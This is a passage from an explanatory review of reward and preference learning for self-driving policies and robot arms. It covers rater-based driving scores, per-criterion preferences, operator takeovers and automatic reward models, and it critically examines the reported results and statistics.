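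Without the controller, Alpamayo's 8.24 was already higher than the 8.13 for the recorded drives, though Rowe and colleagues measured that figure on the full validation set. The higher score doesn't show that the model drives more safely than the people and software in the recordings, because the score doesn't account for whether a plan hits anything.

### What happens when the car follows the plan

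Like the quadruped's offline test, this one starts every plan from a recorded position, so small errors can't build up. If a policy aims 0.3 metres too far left for each second, every plan it makes might stay within the tolerance. On the road, the car would be 1.5 metres off course after 5 seconds unless the policy corrected itself.

A closed-loop test lets the car move, updates what its sensors detect and then has the policy generate a new plan. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not run one, which they describe as a limitation, and explain that simulating realistic camera images would have required too much computing.

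The most direct evidence on the question comes from a supplement to the conference version of Waymo's *WOD-E2E* (2026). In its tests, a simulated car followed rated motions while other road users reacted to it, and the results were scored automatically for collisions, leaving the road, progress and similar outcomes. The Rater Feedback Score agreed with the simulator on the best motion 82 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for average distance. The paper concludes that the score is "a reliable proxy for closed-loop safety".

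That claim is too strong, because the simulated car followed a fixed motion and no policy had to recover from its own mistakes. The supplement doesn't give the number of scenes or report collisions separately, and the agreement could come partly from progress. If the motions were the three that people had scored, the experiment mainly tested the raters' judgment and didn't test the tolerances, the steep drop or the floor, which determine the score of a new plan. It does suggest that the raters recognised good manoeuvres.

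Other open-loop scores vary in how well they match closed-loop results. Wang and colleagues, at the engineering company Bosch, compared published results for driving policies on recorded data and in a closed-loop simulator. For seven policies, average distance from the recorded path was not significantly correlated with the closed-loop score. They report a rank correlation of −0.36, although the values in their table give −0.14. For eight policies, NAVSIM's formula had a correlation of 0.90 with the closed-loop score. They didn't test the Rater Feedback Score, so these results don't show how well it would match closed-loop results.

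Their comparison also shows that a closed-loop score can be a poor measure of safety. Of the eight policies, SafeDrive had the best collision record on recorded data and ranked third on NAVSIM's formula, but it ranked fifth in the simulator. Wang and colleagues attribute the lower simulator ranking to its cautious driving. The simulator multiplies a car's score by 0.7 for driving too slowly, the same penalty as for running a red light, and by 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian. NAVSIM's collision measure correlated only 0.45 with the simulator's score, compared with 0.83 for its progress measure.

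Seo and Joa also report closed-loop results. In simulated scenes reconstructed from real drives, Alpamayo passed 262 of 300 scenes and caused 7 collisions with a controller, compared with 252 passes and 13 collisions without one. But they trained that controller to stay close to recorded paths, not to raise the rater score, so the result isn't evidence for learning from raters. *GGDriver* also reports both the Rater Feedback Score and closed-loop simulator results. If more papers reported both, researchers could repeat the comparison that Wang and colleagues made for NAVSIM.

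A more direct experiment would run Poutine-Base and the final Poutine through the same closed-loop scenes and count the collisions each causes. The two differ only in their training on the raters' scores, so any reliable difference would come from that training. No published study appears to have done this or compared the Rater Feedback Score with crash rates on public roads.

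## Comparing arm movements on several criteria at once

A robot arm can put a plate on a table in 8 seconds by dropping it the last 3 centimetres, or in 14 seconds by setting it down gently. A rater asked which motion is better must weigh speed against care, and may weigh them differently another day. Waymo's rubric settled such conflicts in advance by fixing the criteria and the deduction for each fault. In Freeform Preference Learning, a method from Torne and colleagues at Stanford University, raters name the criteria themselves and choose a winner on each one.

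### What an overall choice leaves out

If raters choose the fast motion half the time and the gentle one the other half, the Bradley-Terry formula fits best when both motions have the same reward. The reward model then gives them equal scores, even if every rater agrees about which was faster and which was gentler. Asking about speed and care separately would have recorded that agreement.

Conflicts like this came up when the Stanford arm moved toast from a tray to a plate. It might pick up the toast with its gripper in one motion, which is unhygienic, and use a spatula but drop the toast in another. Raters had no obvious way to choose between the two.

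Even when a rater answers consistently, the reward model can learn the wrong reason for the choice, such as "left" instead of "wide" in the corridor example. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026), the rater adds a reason, such as "because it picks up the large box". Software splits its numerical description of each motion into a part that matches the reason and a part that doesn't, then trains the reward model to predict the choice mainly from the matching part. This made the reward model up to 1.5 times as accurate as the alternatives in simulated tests, including one in which large and small objects swapped colours after training.

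Raters can also tick reasons for their choices on a list, as in Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*. A simulated off-road robot reached its goal in 77.5 per cent of runs with a reward learned from 350 such answers, and in 67.5 per cent without any human feedback. This comparison measures the benefit of the feedback as a whole, so it doesn't show how much the reasons added.

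### A separate score for each criterion

In Freeform Preference Learning, a rater watches two complete recordings side by side and, for each criterion, picks a winner or calls a tie. The software discards ties. The reward model is a large neural network that takes a question such as "What is the score for speed?", followed by images from two cameras, and outputs a score. Because the criteria are written in words, one model can handle all of them and can learn that "fast" and "efficient" mean much the same thing.

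The loss adds up the Bradley-Terry loss over every criterion the rater judged:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum_{\text{pairs}} \sum_{k} \log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(W_k \mid c_k)\, -\, r(L_k \mid c_k))}}$$

Here c_k is the wording of a criterion, W_k is the motion that won on it and L_k is the motion that lost. If the fast motion scores 1 point higher on speed, the model predicts a 73 per cent chance that a rater calls it faster. If the gentle motion scores 2 points higher on care, the model predicts an 88 per cent chance that it wins on that criterion. If a rater gives both answers, they add 0.31 and 0.13 to the loss. The two answers don't conflict, because they concern different scores.

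Training then goes through these steps:

1. Raters compare pairs of recorded motions.
2. Engineers fit the reward model to all the answers collected so far.
3. They choose a set of criteria for the policy, merging those that mean the same thing, and use the reward model to score every recorded motion on each one.
4. They retrain the policy on these motions, with the scores as an extra input.
5. The arm tries out the new policy, and its attempts join the recordings for the next round.

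The policy is a vision-language-action model called π0.5, which receives the scores as text after the instruction. For the toast, the added text might be "speed: 0.5" and "hygiene: 2.0". The scores are standardised, so 2.0 means two standard deviations above the average recorded motion.

A rater who reports only which motion was faster and which was gentler doesn't show how much speed she would give up for gentleness. Overall choices between a wide pass and a quick one can show this kind of trade-off, such as how many seconds a metre of clearance is worth to her. With separate answers, the operator has to decide the trade-off later, when choosing which scores to request.

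### Four tasks on a Franka arm

Torne and colleagues tested the method on a Franka arm, with 20 trials per method on each task. The arm had to lay a table with two plates, a cup and cutlery, move toast to a plate, fold a pair of shorts three times, and put a cube in a chosen bowl.

The study compared Freeform Preference Learning with four policies. Two were trained by imitation, one on demonstrations alone and one on demonstrations plus the robot's successful attempts. The other two learned from overall choices. One used the same number of pairs as Freeform Preference Learning, and the other used several times as many to bring its number of labels closer to that method's.

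| Training | Table | Toast | Shorts | Cube | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 68% | 15% | 10% | 33% | 31% |
| Demonstrations and successful attempts | 65% | 30% | 25% | 29% | 37% |
| Overall choices, same number of pairs | 64% | 0% | 25% | 43% | 33% |
| Overall choices, extra pairs | 77% | 10% | 30% | 19% | 34% |
| Freeform Preference Learning | 94% | 70% | 55% | 81% | 75% |

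The average is 38 percentage points above that of the second-best method, which copied successful attempts. But the cube task inflates that gap. It tests whether an operator can direct the arm to one of three bowls by requesting a high score for that bowl. The other policies had no separate score for each bowl, so they did about as well as choosing at random. Without the cube task, the averages are 73 and 40 per cent, a gap of 33 points.

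The toast result is the clearest. If two methods were equally good, a difference as large as 14 successes to 6 would arise by chance about one time in 40. For the shorts, a difference as large as 11 to 6 would arise about one time in five. The table-laying figures probably include partial credit, because their reported errors are too small for 20 trials scored only as pass or fail.

### Correct placement without care

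Policies trained on successful attempts learned to put the plates, cup and cutlery in the right places, but they often dropped the plates. The label for correct placement is the same whether the arm lowers a plate or drops it, so the policies also learned from attempts that included drops.

A stricter definition of success would leave too few examples. If the arm places each of the four items correctly 70 per cent of the time, it lays the whole table correctly in 24 attempts out of 100. If it is also gentle with half of its correct placements, only one or two attempts in 100 are both correct and gentle throughout. Comparisons can also use the other attempts, because a rater can say which of two failures handled the cup better.

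The evidence about care is weaker than the evidence about success rates, because Torne and colleagues describe the dropped plates but don't count them. Their example instruction for laying the table has scores for the placement of each item and for formality, but none for care. Raters may have marked down a dropped plate under "quality of placement", in which case the policy learned to be careful without a separate score for care.

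The only success-based method they tried on the physical arm was copying successful attempts. They tested a stronger method, which estimates how much each action improves the chance of success, only in simulation.

### Where overall choices came close

One simulated task was to put bread and then a can in the correct containers without dropping either. Freeform Preference Learning succeeded 84 per cent of the time. Learning from overall choices succeeded 79 per cent of the time with the same number of labels and 73 per cent with the same number of pairs. The two methods based on success reached only 9 and 17 per cent. Asking people for preferences clearly helped here, but the 5-point advantage of separate criteria is smaller than the 9-point standard error on the 84 per cent result.

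The way the policy used the scores mattered more. Torne and colleagues also averaged the scores from the reward model trained on separate criteria and used the average to decide how strongly the policy should copy each motion. Success fell to 18 per cent. Most of the benefit in this task therefore seems to come from giving the policy the scores as an input, and the policies trained on overall choices also received scores this way.

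Separate criteria helped more in a task where the arm put a nut on one of two pegs. The demonstrations included fast and slow motions to the left peg but only slow ones to the right. With Freeform Preference Learning, the arm reached the right peg in about 253 time steps, compared with more than 390 when trained on overall choices. It combined the speed of the fast left-peg demonstrations with the destination of the right-peg ones.

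Torne and colleagues also say that only their method could be redirected to the left peg without retraining. Their detailed results don't support this, because the policies trained on overall choices succeeded there at least 96 per cent of the time, though more slowly. Requesting a low overall score may have been enough to send the nut to the peg that raters didn't want.

### Time per label and time per pair

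For the toast task, raters made more than 1,477 judgments on 295 pairs of videos, or about five per pair. They used 41 names for their criteria, and the researchers grouped these names into six topics. Across the experiments, each judgment took a little over half as long as an overall choice, because the rater watched the two videos once and then answered several questions.

Torne and colleagues report that a judgment on one criterion was on average 1.85 times as fast as an overall choice, so judging a pair on all five criteria takes as long as about 2.7 overall choices (5/1.85). If that average holds for the toast task, rating the 295 pairs took about as long as making 800 overall choices. The policy trained on extra pairs learned from 1,492 overall choices, which would have taken nearly twice as long, and it still succeeded in only 10 per cent of trials.

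The toast task is also the clearest test of letting raters choose their own criteria. The paper's appendix lists the criteria for the other three tasks as fixed in advance, although elsewhere the paper describes raters writing their own for the shorts-folding task. As the folding improved, raters paid less attention to whether each fold had happened and more to wrinkles and alignment. The paper doesn't give the number of raters, but it lists collecting preferences among the contributions of three of its authors. Raters who know the method less well might choose criteria that are harder to learn from.

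### Why a high score is not a limit

Torne and colleagues name the danger of pointing a knife at somebody nearby, but none of the criteria they list for their own table task covers it. A rater making an overall choice can reject a motion for any reason, including one she hasn't put into words. With separate criteria, a danger affects the training only if somebody names it or counts it under another heading. A rater can easily add a criterion in free text, but she first has to notice the danger in a recording. The new criterion may also be lost when engineers reduce dozens of names to the few criteria the policy receives.

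Naming a criterion still doesn't set a limit. Plates in the recordings might hit the table at 0.5 metres per second on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the score for care is the number of standard deviations below that average, an operator who requests a score of 2 is requesting an impact at 0.3 metres per second. If the plate breaks at anything above 0.25, an arm that does exactly what the operator requested will break it. The next round of recordings changes the average, so a score of 2 would then mean a different speed.

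An operator might also request high scores for both speed and care when no recorded motion scores high on both. The nut task shows that the policy can sometimes combine qualities it has seen only separately. But nobody has judged the motion the policy would produce for this request, and it might be fast but careless.

The names of the criteria can also cause mistakes. One toast criterion is called "destroying the toast", but raters chose the motion they preferred on each criterion, so a high score should mean less destruction. An operator who requests −2, expecting very little damage, would be asking for the kind of motion raters liked least.

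### "Move farther from the stove"

A person can also watch one motion and say how to change it. *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (Yang, Jun and colleagues, 2024) describes how to turn a comment such as "move farther from the stove" into a preference for a motion the robot has never made.

The software first learns from pairs of motions, each pair labelled with a sentence describing the difference. It represents every motion as a list of numbers, φ, and every sentence as a change to that list, ψ. To interpret a person's comment on a motion, it adds the comment's ψ to the motion's φ and treats the result as an imaginary motion that the person chose over the one shown.

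In a simplified version with only two numbers, distance from the stove and speed, the motion shown might be (0.2, 0.5), and a comment asking for more distance might add (0.3, 0). The reward model learns to score the resulting imagined motion, (0.5, 0.5), above the original. Because the person could have said "move faster" but didn't, the model also learns to score (0.5, 0.5) above a faster motion such as (0.2, 0.8). One comment therefore indicates both how to improve the motion and which improvement matters most.

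In *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback* (Hirota, Yang and colleagues, 2025), ten people taught a physical robot arm to pick up a spoon while avoiding a pan. Each person gave 20 comments in one session and made 20 pairwise choices in another, and half started with comments and half with choices. Survey ratings averaged 23.9 per cent higher for comments. Each comment took 11.3 per cent less time than a choice, even including typing, because people watched one motion instead of two. Nine people found comments time-efficient, compared with one for choices, but more people found choices convenient (eight, compared with six for comments).

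The preparation took more work than those times suggest. The researchers recorded 321 motions and matched them with 496 sentences about speed, distance from the pan and success with the spoon. After the training, the software only had to find the best of 32 recorded motions, so the study didn't test whether a robot could learn a new movement from comments.

The software can also misinterpret what people say. In two simulated settings, it matched sentences to the correct direction of change 85 and 83 per cent of the time. If it gets the direction wrong for "move farther from the pan", the reward will favour moving closer. Hirota and colleagues add that it can handle only objects included in its training and can't interpret vague advice such as "Be careful around that stove." Even when it interprets a comment correctly, "farther" indicates a direction but not a minimum distance.

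### Scoring how well a robot peels an apple

Some criteria are easier to score than to compare. In *How to Peel with a Knife*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained a Kinova arm to peel fruit and vegetables. One expert scored the demonstrations, labelling the thickness of the peel twice per second of recording and giving each complete stroke an overall score from 0 to 9.

Software converts both judgments to a scale from 0 to 1 and combines them:

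$$r = \begin{cases} t & \text{if } t < 0.1 \\ \alpha t + (1-\alpha)\,q & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here t is the thickness score, q is the overall score, and α is 0.85 for apples and 0.75 for potatoes. An apple peel with ideal thickness but an overall score of 0.4 receives 0.91. When the blade cuts far too deep, t is 0, so that moment receives 0 however good the rest of the stroke looks.

The researchers first trained a policy on the demonstrations. They then kept it fixed and trained a small network to correct its movements, giving more weight to recorded actions with high rewards. They ran each version five times on each food and counted an overall score above 3 as a success.

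| Training | Apples peeled | Potatoes peeled |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Corrections from thickness scores | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Corrections from overall scores | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Corrections from both | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

Five trials are too few to establish that the corrections raised the success rate, and Lin and colleagues warn against relying on small differences. The average overall score, which provides more detail, rose from 3.8 to 7.1 for apples and from 5.9 to 7.3 for potatoes when both kinds of score were used. With either kind alone, the average did not improve. Thickness labels can't capture whether a peel is long and continuous, and a single score for a whole stroke doesn't show which moments spoiled it.

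The rule for very thick peel works somewhat like a limit, because a good appearance can't make up for cutting too deep. But it affects only the training reward, so it can't stop the blade while the arm is peeling. The training formula also gives zero-reward actions less weight than good ones without excluding them, so even the worst cuts have some influence on the corrections.

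## Operators who take over a running robot

An operator who watches the peeling arm and can take control of it may be able to stop the blade before it cuts too deep. Taking over is also a kind of choice, because the person replaces the action the robot was about to take with a different one. Software can then store the person's action as the better of the two.

Suppose a robot arm has to press a desk bell from directly above, because a push from the side would tip the bell over. The arm is too far left and is coming down at an angle. Its next command would move it 2 centimetres right and 2 centimetres down. The operator takes over and moves it 2 centimetres right without lowering it. The software saves what the robot sensed at that moment, with the operator's action marked as preferred and the robot's as rejected.

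A takeover can be treated as a pairwise comparison in which the operator's action is preferred to the robot's. However, nobody saw the rejected action happen, and the robot might have corrected itself a moment later. Operators also react late. If the arm receives 20 commands a second and the operator needs half a second to respond, the command that alarmed them came ten commands before the one in the pair. Three methods for robot arms, HAPO, OHP-RL and PACT, use takeovers in different ways.

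### HAPO: the last ten actions

A physical robot can't return to an earlier moment and try the other action, so it is hard to collect pairs of actions that start from the same moment. In *Robotic Policy Learning via Human-assisted Action Preference Optimization*, Xia, Yang and colleagues (2025) therefore label actions individually as desirable or undesirable. The ten actions before a takeover count as undesirable. Demonstrations, the operator's corrections and all the robot's other actions count as desirable. Training makes desirable actions more probable and undesirable ones less so, while limiting how far the policy moves from its original version.

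The policy is a vision-language-action model that picks each movement from a numbered list. Ordinary training treats a choice one place away from the right movement as just as wrong as a choice 100 places away. HAPO corrects for this by measuring the distance between the movement the policy predicts and the recorded one. It then weights each action by

$$\lambda_{\text{desirable}} = 1 - e^{-\beta w}, \qquad \lambda_{\text{undesirable}} = e^{-\beta w}$$

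where w is that action's share of the total error in the training batch and β is a constant. If β is 5, a desirable action with 40 per cent of the error gets a weight of 0.86, and one with 5 per cent gets 0.22. For undesirable actions the order reverses, with weights of 0.14 and 0.78, because a small error means that the policy still predicts the movement that led to the takeover.

In simulation, Xia and colleagues collected 50 runs with takeovers for each of four tasks. Preference training with the new weights raised average success from 40.5 to 48 per cent. Without the weights, preference training gave 43.5 per cent, and imitating the corrections gave 39 per cent. With 50 trials per task, two equally good policies would differ by 7.5 points or more about one time in six.

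A physical arm then had to fit a square block onto a stick. It succeeded in 17 of 20 trials after training on 20 runs with takeovers, compared with 13 before training and 13 after imitation training. The researchers also tested it with the stick moved, with the stick a different colour and with a different tablecloth. Across all four conditions, HAPO succeeded in 45 of 80 trials and the original policy in 25, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Another preference method succeeded in 36, which is too close to HAPO's result to show that HAPO is better.

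### OHP-RL: a direction to move in

The bell task comes from Mo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OHP-RL*, who trained a Franka arm by reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise. At each step of a takeover, their software stores the operator's action and the action the policy proposed in the same state. Besides seeking the reward, the policy learns to reduce

$$\text{loss} = g\,\big(\lVert a - a_{\text{operator}} \rVert - \lVert a - a_{\text{rejected}} \rVert\big)$$

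Here a is the policy's current action and g is a gate between 0 and 1 that sets how much the preference counts.

If we ignore the gate, a policy that still comes down diagonally in the bell example has a loss of 2 − 0 = 2. A policy that copies the operator has a loss of −2, and so does one that moves 2 centimetres right and 1 centimetre up, since 1 − 3 = −2. The loss therefore pushes the policy away from the mistake without requiring it to match the operator exactly.

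The gate depends on the values of the two actions, meaning learned estimates of the reward that will follow each one. Its target is

$$g_{\text{target}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(Q(\text{operator}) - Q(\text{policy}))}}$$

where Q is the value. When the policy's current action is as good as the operator's, the target is 0.5. With a single reward of 1, values should lie roughly between 0 and 1, which keeps the target between 0.27 and 0.73. The preference therefore weakens as the policy improves but doesn't disappear. In states without a takeover, training pushes the gate towards zero.

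| Method | Use of takeovers | Bell | Rolling a ball | Moving a sandbag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | Imitates corrections | 64% | 26% | 12% |
| HIL-SERL | Adds corrections to practice data | 98% | 36% | 16% |
| SIL-RI | Also trains a separate imitator | 100% | 46% | 66% |
| HACO | Learns values from takeovers, without the task reward | 0% | 6% | 4% |
| Modified PVP | Learns values from takeovers and the task reward | 100% | 32% | 34% |
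| OHP-RL | Adds gated preferences | 100% | 70% | 68% |

These are success rates without an operator. Mo and colleagues don't give the number of trials, but every rate is an even percentage, which fits 50 trials per task. If there were 50, chance alone would produce OHP-RL's lead over SIL-RI on the ball about one time in 40, and its lead on the sandbag would be a single trial.

On the bell task, the easiest one, training on preferences without the reward cut success to 34 per cent, and fixing the gate at 0.5 cut it to 76 per cent. With a gate trained towards a constant target, the arm still reached 100 per cent success but took 3.0 seconds per press instead of 2.4. So comparing values made the arm faster on this task, but the researchers didn't test whether it improved success on the harder ones.

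### PACT: less credit for steps before a rescue

When an operator rescues a run and the task succeeds, reinforcement learning credits every step for the success, including mistakes, such as a bad descent, that made the rescue necessary. In *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) designed PACT to reduce the credit given to those mistakes.

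PACT first learns to estimate progress from 20 demonstrations, assuming that progress rises evenly from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. Before each takeover, it looks for a drop in estimated progress of more than 0.045 within four steps. It counts the robot's behaviour as bad from that drop until estimated progress recovers or the operator steps in.

At the first step of the takeover, PACT compares the values of the two actions and lowers the target value of each step in the bad stretch by

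$$\max\big(Q(\text{robot}) - Q(\text{operator}),\, 0\big) \times e^{-3d}$$

where d is 0 at the end of the stretch and 1 at its start. Suppose the learned values are 0.7 for the diagonal descent and 0.5 for the operator's level movement. The last bad step then loses 0.2, the middle one 0.045 and the first 0.01. If the operator's action already has the higher value, nothing changes. A separate term pulls the policy towards the operator's action and away from the robot's.

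Liu and colleagues compared PACT with HIL-SERL on a Galaxea A1X arm. Each cell below gives HIL-SERL's result first.

| Task | Success | Steps under operator control | Training time in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press a toaster handle | 85% → 95% | 43.6% → 19.1% | 23.2 → 21.4 |
| Insert a block | 73% → 90% | 45.3% → 32.5% | 51.8 → 30.3 |
| Pick up a toy banana | 67% → 95% | 35.8% → 26.1% | 75.0 → 46.6 |
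| Move an aubergine to a plate | 55% → 70% | 54.9% → 36.6% | 110.8 → 94.5 |
| Move a part between pegs | 10% → 62.5% | 56.0% → 47.2% | 142.6 → 122.1 |
| Average | 58.0% → 82.5% | 47.1% → 32.3% | 80.7 → 63.0 |

The 24.5 per cent gain in average success given in the paper's abstract is in percentage points. It is a 42 per cent improvement on HIL-SERL's success rate of 58 per cent. Much of the gain comes from the peg task, as the other four tasks gained 17.5 points on average. The figure of 1.3 times faster convergence is the ratio of the training times, 80.7 to 63.0. HIL-SERL's policies were still less successful at the end of training, so the ratio doesn't compare how long each method took to reach the same success rate.

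Liu and colleagues don't say how many trials they ran. The number may have varied, because a result of 62.5 per cent is possible with 8, 16 or 40 trials, but 73 per cent isn't possible with any of those numbers. Without the trial counts, nobody can calculate how much of the gain might be due to chance.

On the block task after 30 minutes, the full method succeeded 90 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent without the value penalty and 80 per cent without the pull towards the operator's action. But the penalty may lower the values too much. On four of the five tasks, PACT's values in the bad stretches were further than HIL-SERL's from the rewards that followed, and always too low. Those rewards came from runs that a person had rescued, though, so they overstate what the robot would have earned alone, and PACT's lower values may be closer to that.

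### Danger, slowness or impatience

A takeover alone doesn't show why the operator stepped in. They may have seen a collision coming or just become tired of waiting. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) had eight people supervise a simulated arm on three tasks, and found that they tended to step in after progress had stalled. The participants had been told to intervene when the robot was failing or making too little progress, so the finding partly reflects those instructions. Even so, when a rule based on stalled progress predicted a takeover, it was right only 17.5 per cent of the time.

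The operator's action was better than the robot's in only 51.8 to 69.9 per cent of corrections, judged by a well-trained reference policy's values. By that measure, a method that always treats the operator's action as the better one would mislabel between 30 and 48 per cent of pairs. But the measure counts only progress towards finishing the task. Backing the arm away from a glass loses progress and may still be the right choice.

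Teegavarapu and colleagues treat takeovers as hints about what to try. Their method, also called Q-OIL, adds a small bonus to the operator's actions without passing it back to the steps before the takeover. The bonus matters less as takeovers become rarer, and the task reward then determines which actions the policy keeps.

OHP-RL also allows for imperfect corrections. In one test on the sandbag task, operators only moved the arm away from danger and didn't guide it back to a good path. OHP-RL's success rate fell from 68 to 52 per cent, while that of SIL-RI, which relies more on imitation, fell from 66 to 30 per cent.

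Neither OHP-RL nor PACT identifies danger directly. OHP-RL's gate compares the chances of finishing the task, so it could weaken a preference for a slow, safe motion over a fast, risky one. This problem doesn't arise on the bell task, because a push from the side also fails. PACT detects lost progress, so it could miss the danger when an arm swings past someone's face on its way to the plate. A "danger" button on the controller would let operators record that they took over because of danger, much as the racing-game raters marked clips as unsafe.

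An operator who doesn't take over may have looked away or decided that a clumsy motion wasn't worth correcting, so the absence of a takeover is ambiguous too. HAPO nevertheless counts every robot action outside its ten-step window as desirable. If a bad grasp causes a drop two seconds later, training may reinforce the grasp and penalise only the last half-second. OHP-RL and PACT use the task reward to learn from actions that didn't prompt a takeover, without assuming the operator approved of them, but that reward doesn't penalise clumsiness if the task succeeds.

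### Being there when it happens

An operator has to be present, able to steer the robot, and quick, whereas a rater can pause and rewatch a recording, and several raters can judge the same clip. An arm moving at 0.3 metres per second travels 15 centimetres in the half-second before the operator reacts. A safety filter can respond faster, but only to dangers that engineers have described. The takeover can also go wrong. *ROVE* (2026), a paper on training humanoid robots, cites work on robot hands in which a mismatch between operator and robot at takeover caused abrupt jumps.

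An operator who takes over a running robot can stop harm that a rater would see only afterwards. The labels from these takeovers also concentrate on mistakes the robot makes, but they don't cover mistakes it hasn't made yet, and they become scarcer as the policy improves.

Operators can step in earlier if they know what the robot plans to do. In *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), operators wore a headset that drew the arm's next 1.5 seconds of planned motion in the workspace. During a takeover, the policy kept making plans without controlling the arm. Software paired each rejected plan with what the arm did instead from the same position. Letting go of the controls counted as accepting the latest plan, which is clearer approval than not intervening.

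Jiang and colleagues compared preference training with imitation on the same corrections, with 25 trials for each of four tasks on a physical arm. Average success was 54 per cent with preferences and 40 per cent with imitation, and most of the gain came from folding a towel and putting a carrot in a pot. When they mixed corrections made with and without the preview, success fell to 12 per cent with preferences but rose to 52 per cent with imitation. They don't explain the drop, but it suggests that preference training can be much more sensitive than imitation to when operators choose to step in.

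Previews also reduced a side effect of late takeovers. Policies that imitated ordinary corrections made 214 unnecessary recovery movements in 120 successful runs, while policies that imitated corrections made using the preview made 21.

### The operator's workload

Researchers usually measure an operator's effort as the share of steps the operator controls. Multiplying that share by training time suggests that PACT reduced hands-on control from about 40 minutes per task to 24. But the operator still had to watch the robot for the whole session, which averaged 63 minutes.

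*Easy-IIL* (2026) and *BlenDAgger* (2026), which describe other ways to learn from corrections, also measure workload with versions of the NASA Task Load Index. In this questionnaire, people rate mental demand, physical demand and frustration, among other things. The papers on HAPO, OHP-RL and PACT report no such ratings, so they don't show how tiring the supervision was.

Interventions became less frequent as training went on. HAPO needed fewer in simulation as the researchers updated the policy after every 20 runs, and OHP-RL needed fewer on all three of its tasks. PACT's intervention rate fell faster than HIL-SERL's. In *I3L* (2026), three operators each supervised 75 attempts to hang up a mug. The cumulative share of time each operator spent in control fell from 16.1 to 11.8 per cent, from 34.6 to 19.9 per cent and from 16.4 to 14.7 per cent.

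One of those operators initially controlled the robot for about twice as much of the time as the other two, so the measure depends on the person as well as the policy. The measure could also fall because an operator gets tired or learns to tolerate clumsy motions. Trials without an operator avoid these problems. In those trials, OHP-RL still failed to roll the ball correctly 30 per cent of the time.

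## Replacing the human judge with an automatic one

Training with PACT took an operator about an hour per task, and the corrections ended when the operator stopped. A program can judge motions at any hour and score every moment of them. The arms in the first case below receive 50 commands a second, so making an espresso in 200 seconds takes 10,000 commands. A person who spent three seconds on each command would need more than eight hours to judge them all.

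An automatic judge saves less human work when one judgment covers a whole attempt. In another experiment described below, a training run lasted 6,000 steps and each attempt lasted at most 70, so a run may have needed as few as 86 human answers. An automatic judge also doesn't put the objects back between attempts.

### Learning from success and time

Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, describe a vision-language-action model from the robotics company Physical Intelligence that improves by practising on physical arms. The model first learns from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many robots. Engineers then give it demonstrations of one task and let it practise. A label marks each attempt as a success or a failure, and software turns that label into a reward for every step:

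$$r_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{at the last step of a success} \\ -C_{\text{fail}} & \text{at the last step of a failure} \\ -1 & \text{at every other step} \end{cases}$$

Here C_fail is a large penalty. A second neural network, the value function, learns to predict the total reward still to come from the camera images and the instruction. When success looks certain, the prediction is roughly minus the number of steps left. When the attempt is going wrong, it is much lower. Software judges a stretch of N steps by comparing the predictions at its start and end:

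$$\text{advantage} = V(\text{end}) - V(\text{start}) - N$$

Suppose the value function predicts 400 more steps, and 50 steps later it predicts 330. The advantage is −330 + 400 − 50 = 20, so the arm is 20 steps ahead of the prediction. If the arm instead drops the cup and the prediction rises to 500, the advantage is −150. One label at the end of each attempt is therefore enough to score every action in it.

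During training, the software adds the text "Advantage: positive" to the policy's input if the advantage is above a threshold for the task, and "Advantage: negative" otherwise. The policy learns to reproduce all the recorded actions, good and bad, and at run time the software supplies the positive label. Torne and colleagues used preference scores in much the same way. The software always labels operators' corrections as positive. Some of those labels are probably wrong, since Teegavarapu and colleagues found that corrections aren't always better than what the robot was about to do.

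Practice more than doubled the robot's successes per hour at making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved its failures. Its success rate was above 90 per cent on every main task except the varied laundry. It made espresso for 13 hours straight and folded unfamiliar clothes in a new home for more than two hours without interruption.

Operators made corrections during some of the practice, so those gains may not come from the learned value function alone. Two other tests used no corrections. On T-shirts and shorts, two rounds of 300 attempts raised the number of successes per hour by 50 per cent. On a stricter task, where the shirt's collar had to face up, the policy succeeded 97 per cent of the time after two rounds of 600 attempts.

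Amin and colleagues acknowledge that their system still relies on people to label outcomes, make corrections and reset the scene. The labels also contain some human judgment about care, because an attempt at making espresso doesn't count as successful if the robot spills anything or drops equipment. Among successful attempts, however, only time affects the score. An arm that bangs the cup down and finishes in 150 seconds scores higher than one that sets it down gently and takes 170.

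### A reward model for many robots

A developer can avoid labelling each attempt by using a reward model trained on data from other people's robots. *ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) describes one built on a general 4-billion-parameter model that takes in images and text. Given an instruction and a video, Robometer estimates progress at each frame and whether the task is complete. Given two videos, it also predicts which one carries out the instruction better.

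Its training data contain more than a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot, along with videos of people and simulated robots. Successful demonstrations supply progress labels, which rise evenly from 0 to 1. This doesn't work for a failed attempt, where progress may rise and then fall. Robometer learns from failures through comparisons instead, and software builds these in three ways:

- It pairs two recordings of the same task and prefers the successful one, or the one with the higher existing progress score.
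- It pairs recordings of different tasks and prefers the one that matches the instruction.
- It plays part of a successful recording backwards and prefers the original.

Nobody had to rate these pairs, although some of the progress scores came from people who had evaluated robots for an earlier project. The pairs compare only how well the robot carried out the instruction, so a rough success always ranks above a careful failure. Because two recordings with full marks don't form a pair, training doesn't compare a gentle success with a rough one.

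Liang and colleagues tested Robometer on 976 new recordings, including some from robots missing from its training data. They measured how well its scores ordered failed, mediocre and successful attempts at the same task, using Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Robometer scored 0.64, meaning it ordered 82 per cent of pairs correctly if none were tied. A version trained only on progress scored 0.31. Adding comparisons to the training raised this to 0.54, and adding failed attempts raised it to 0.64.

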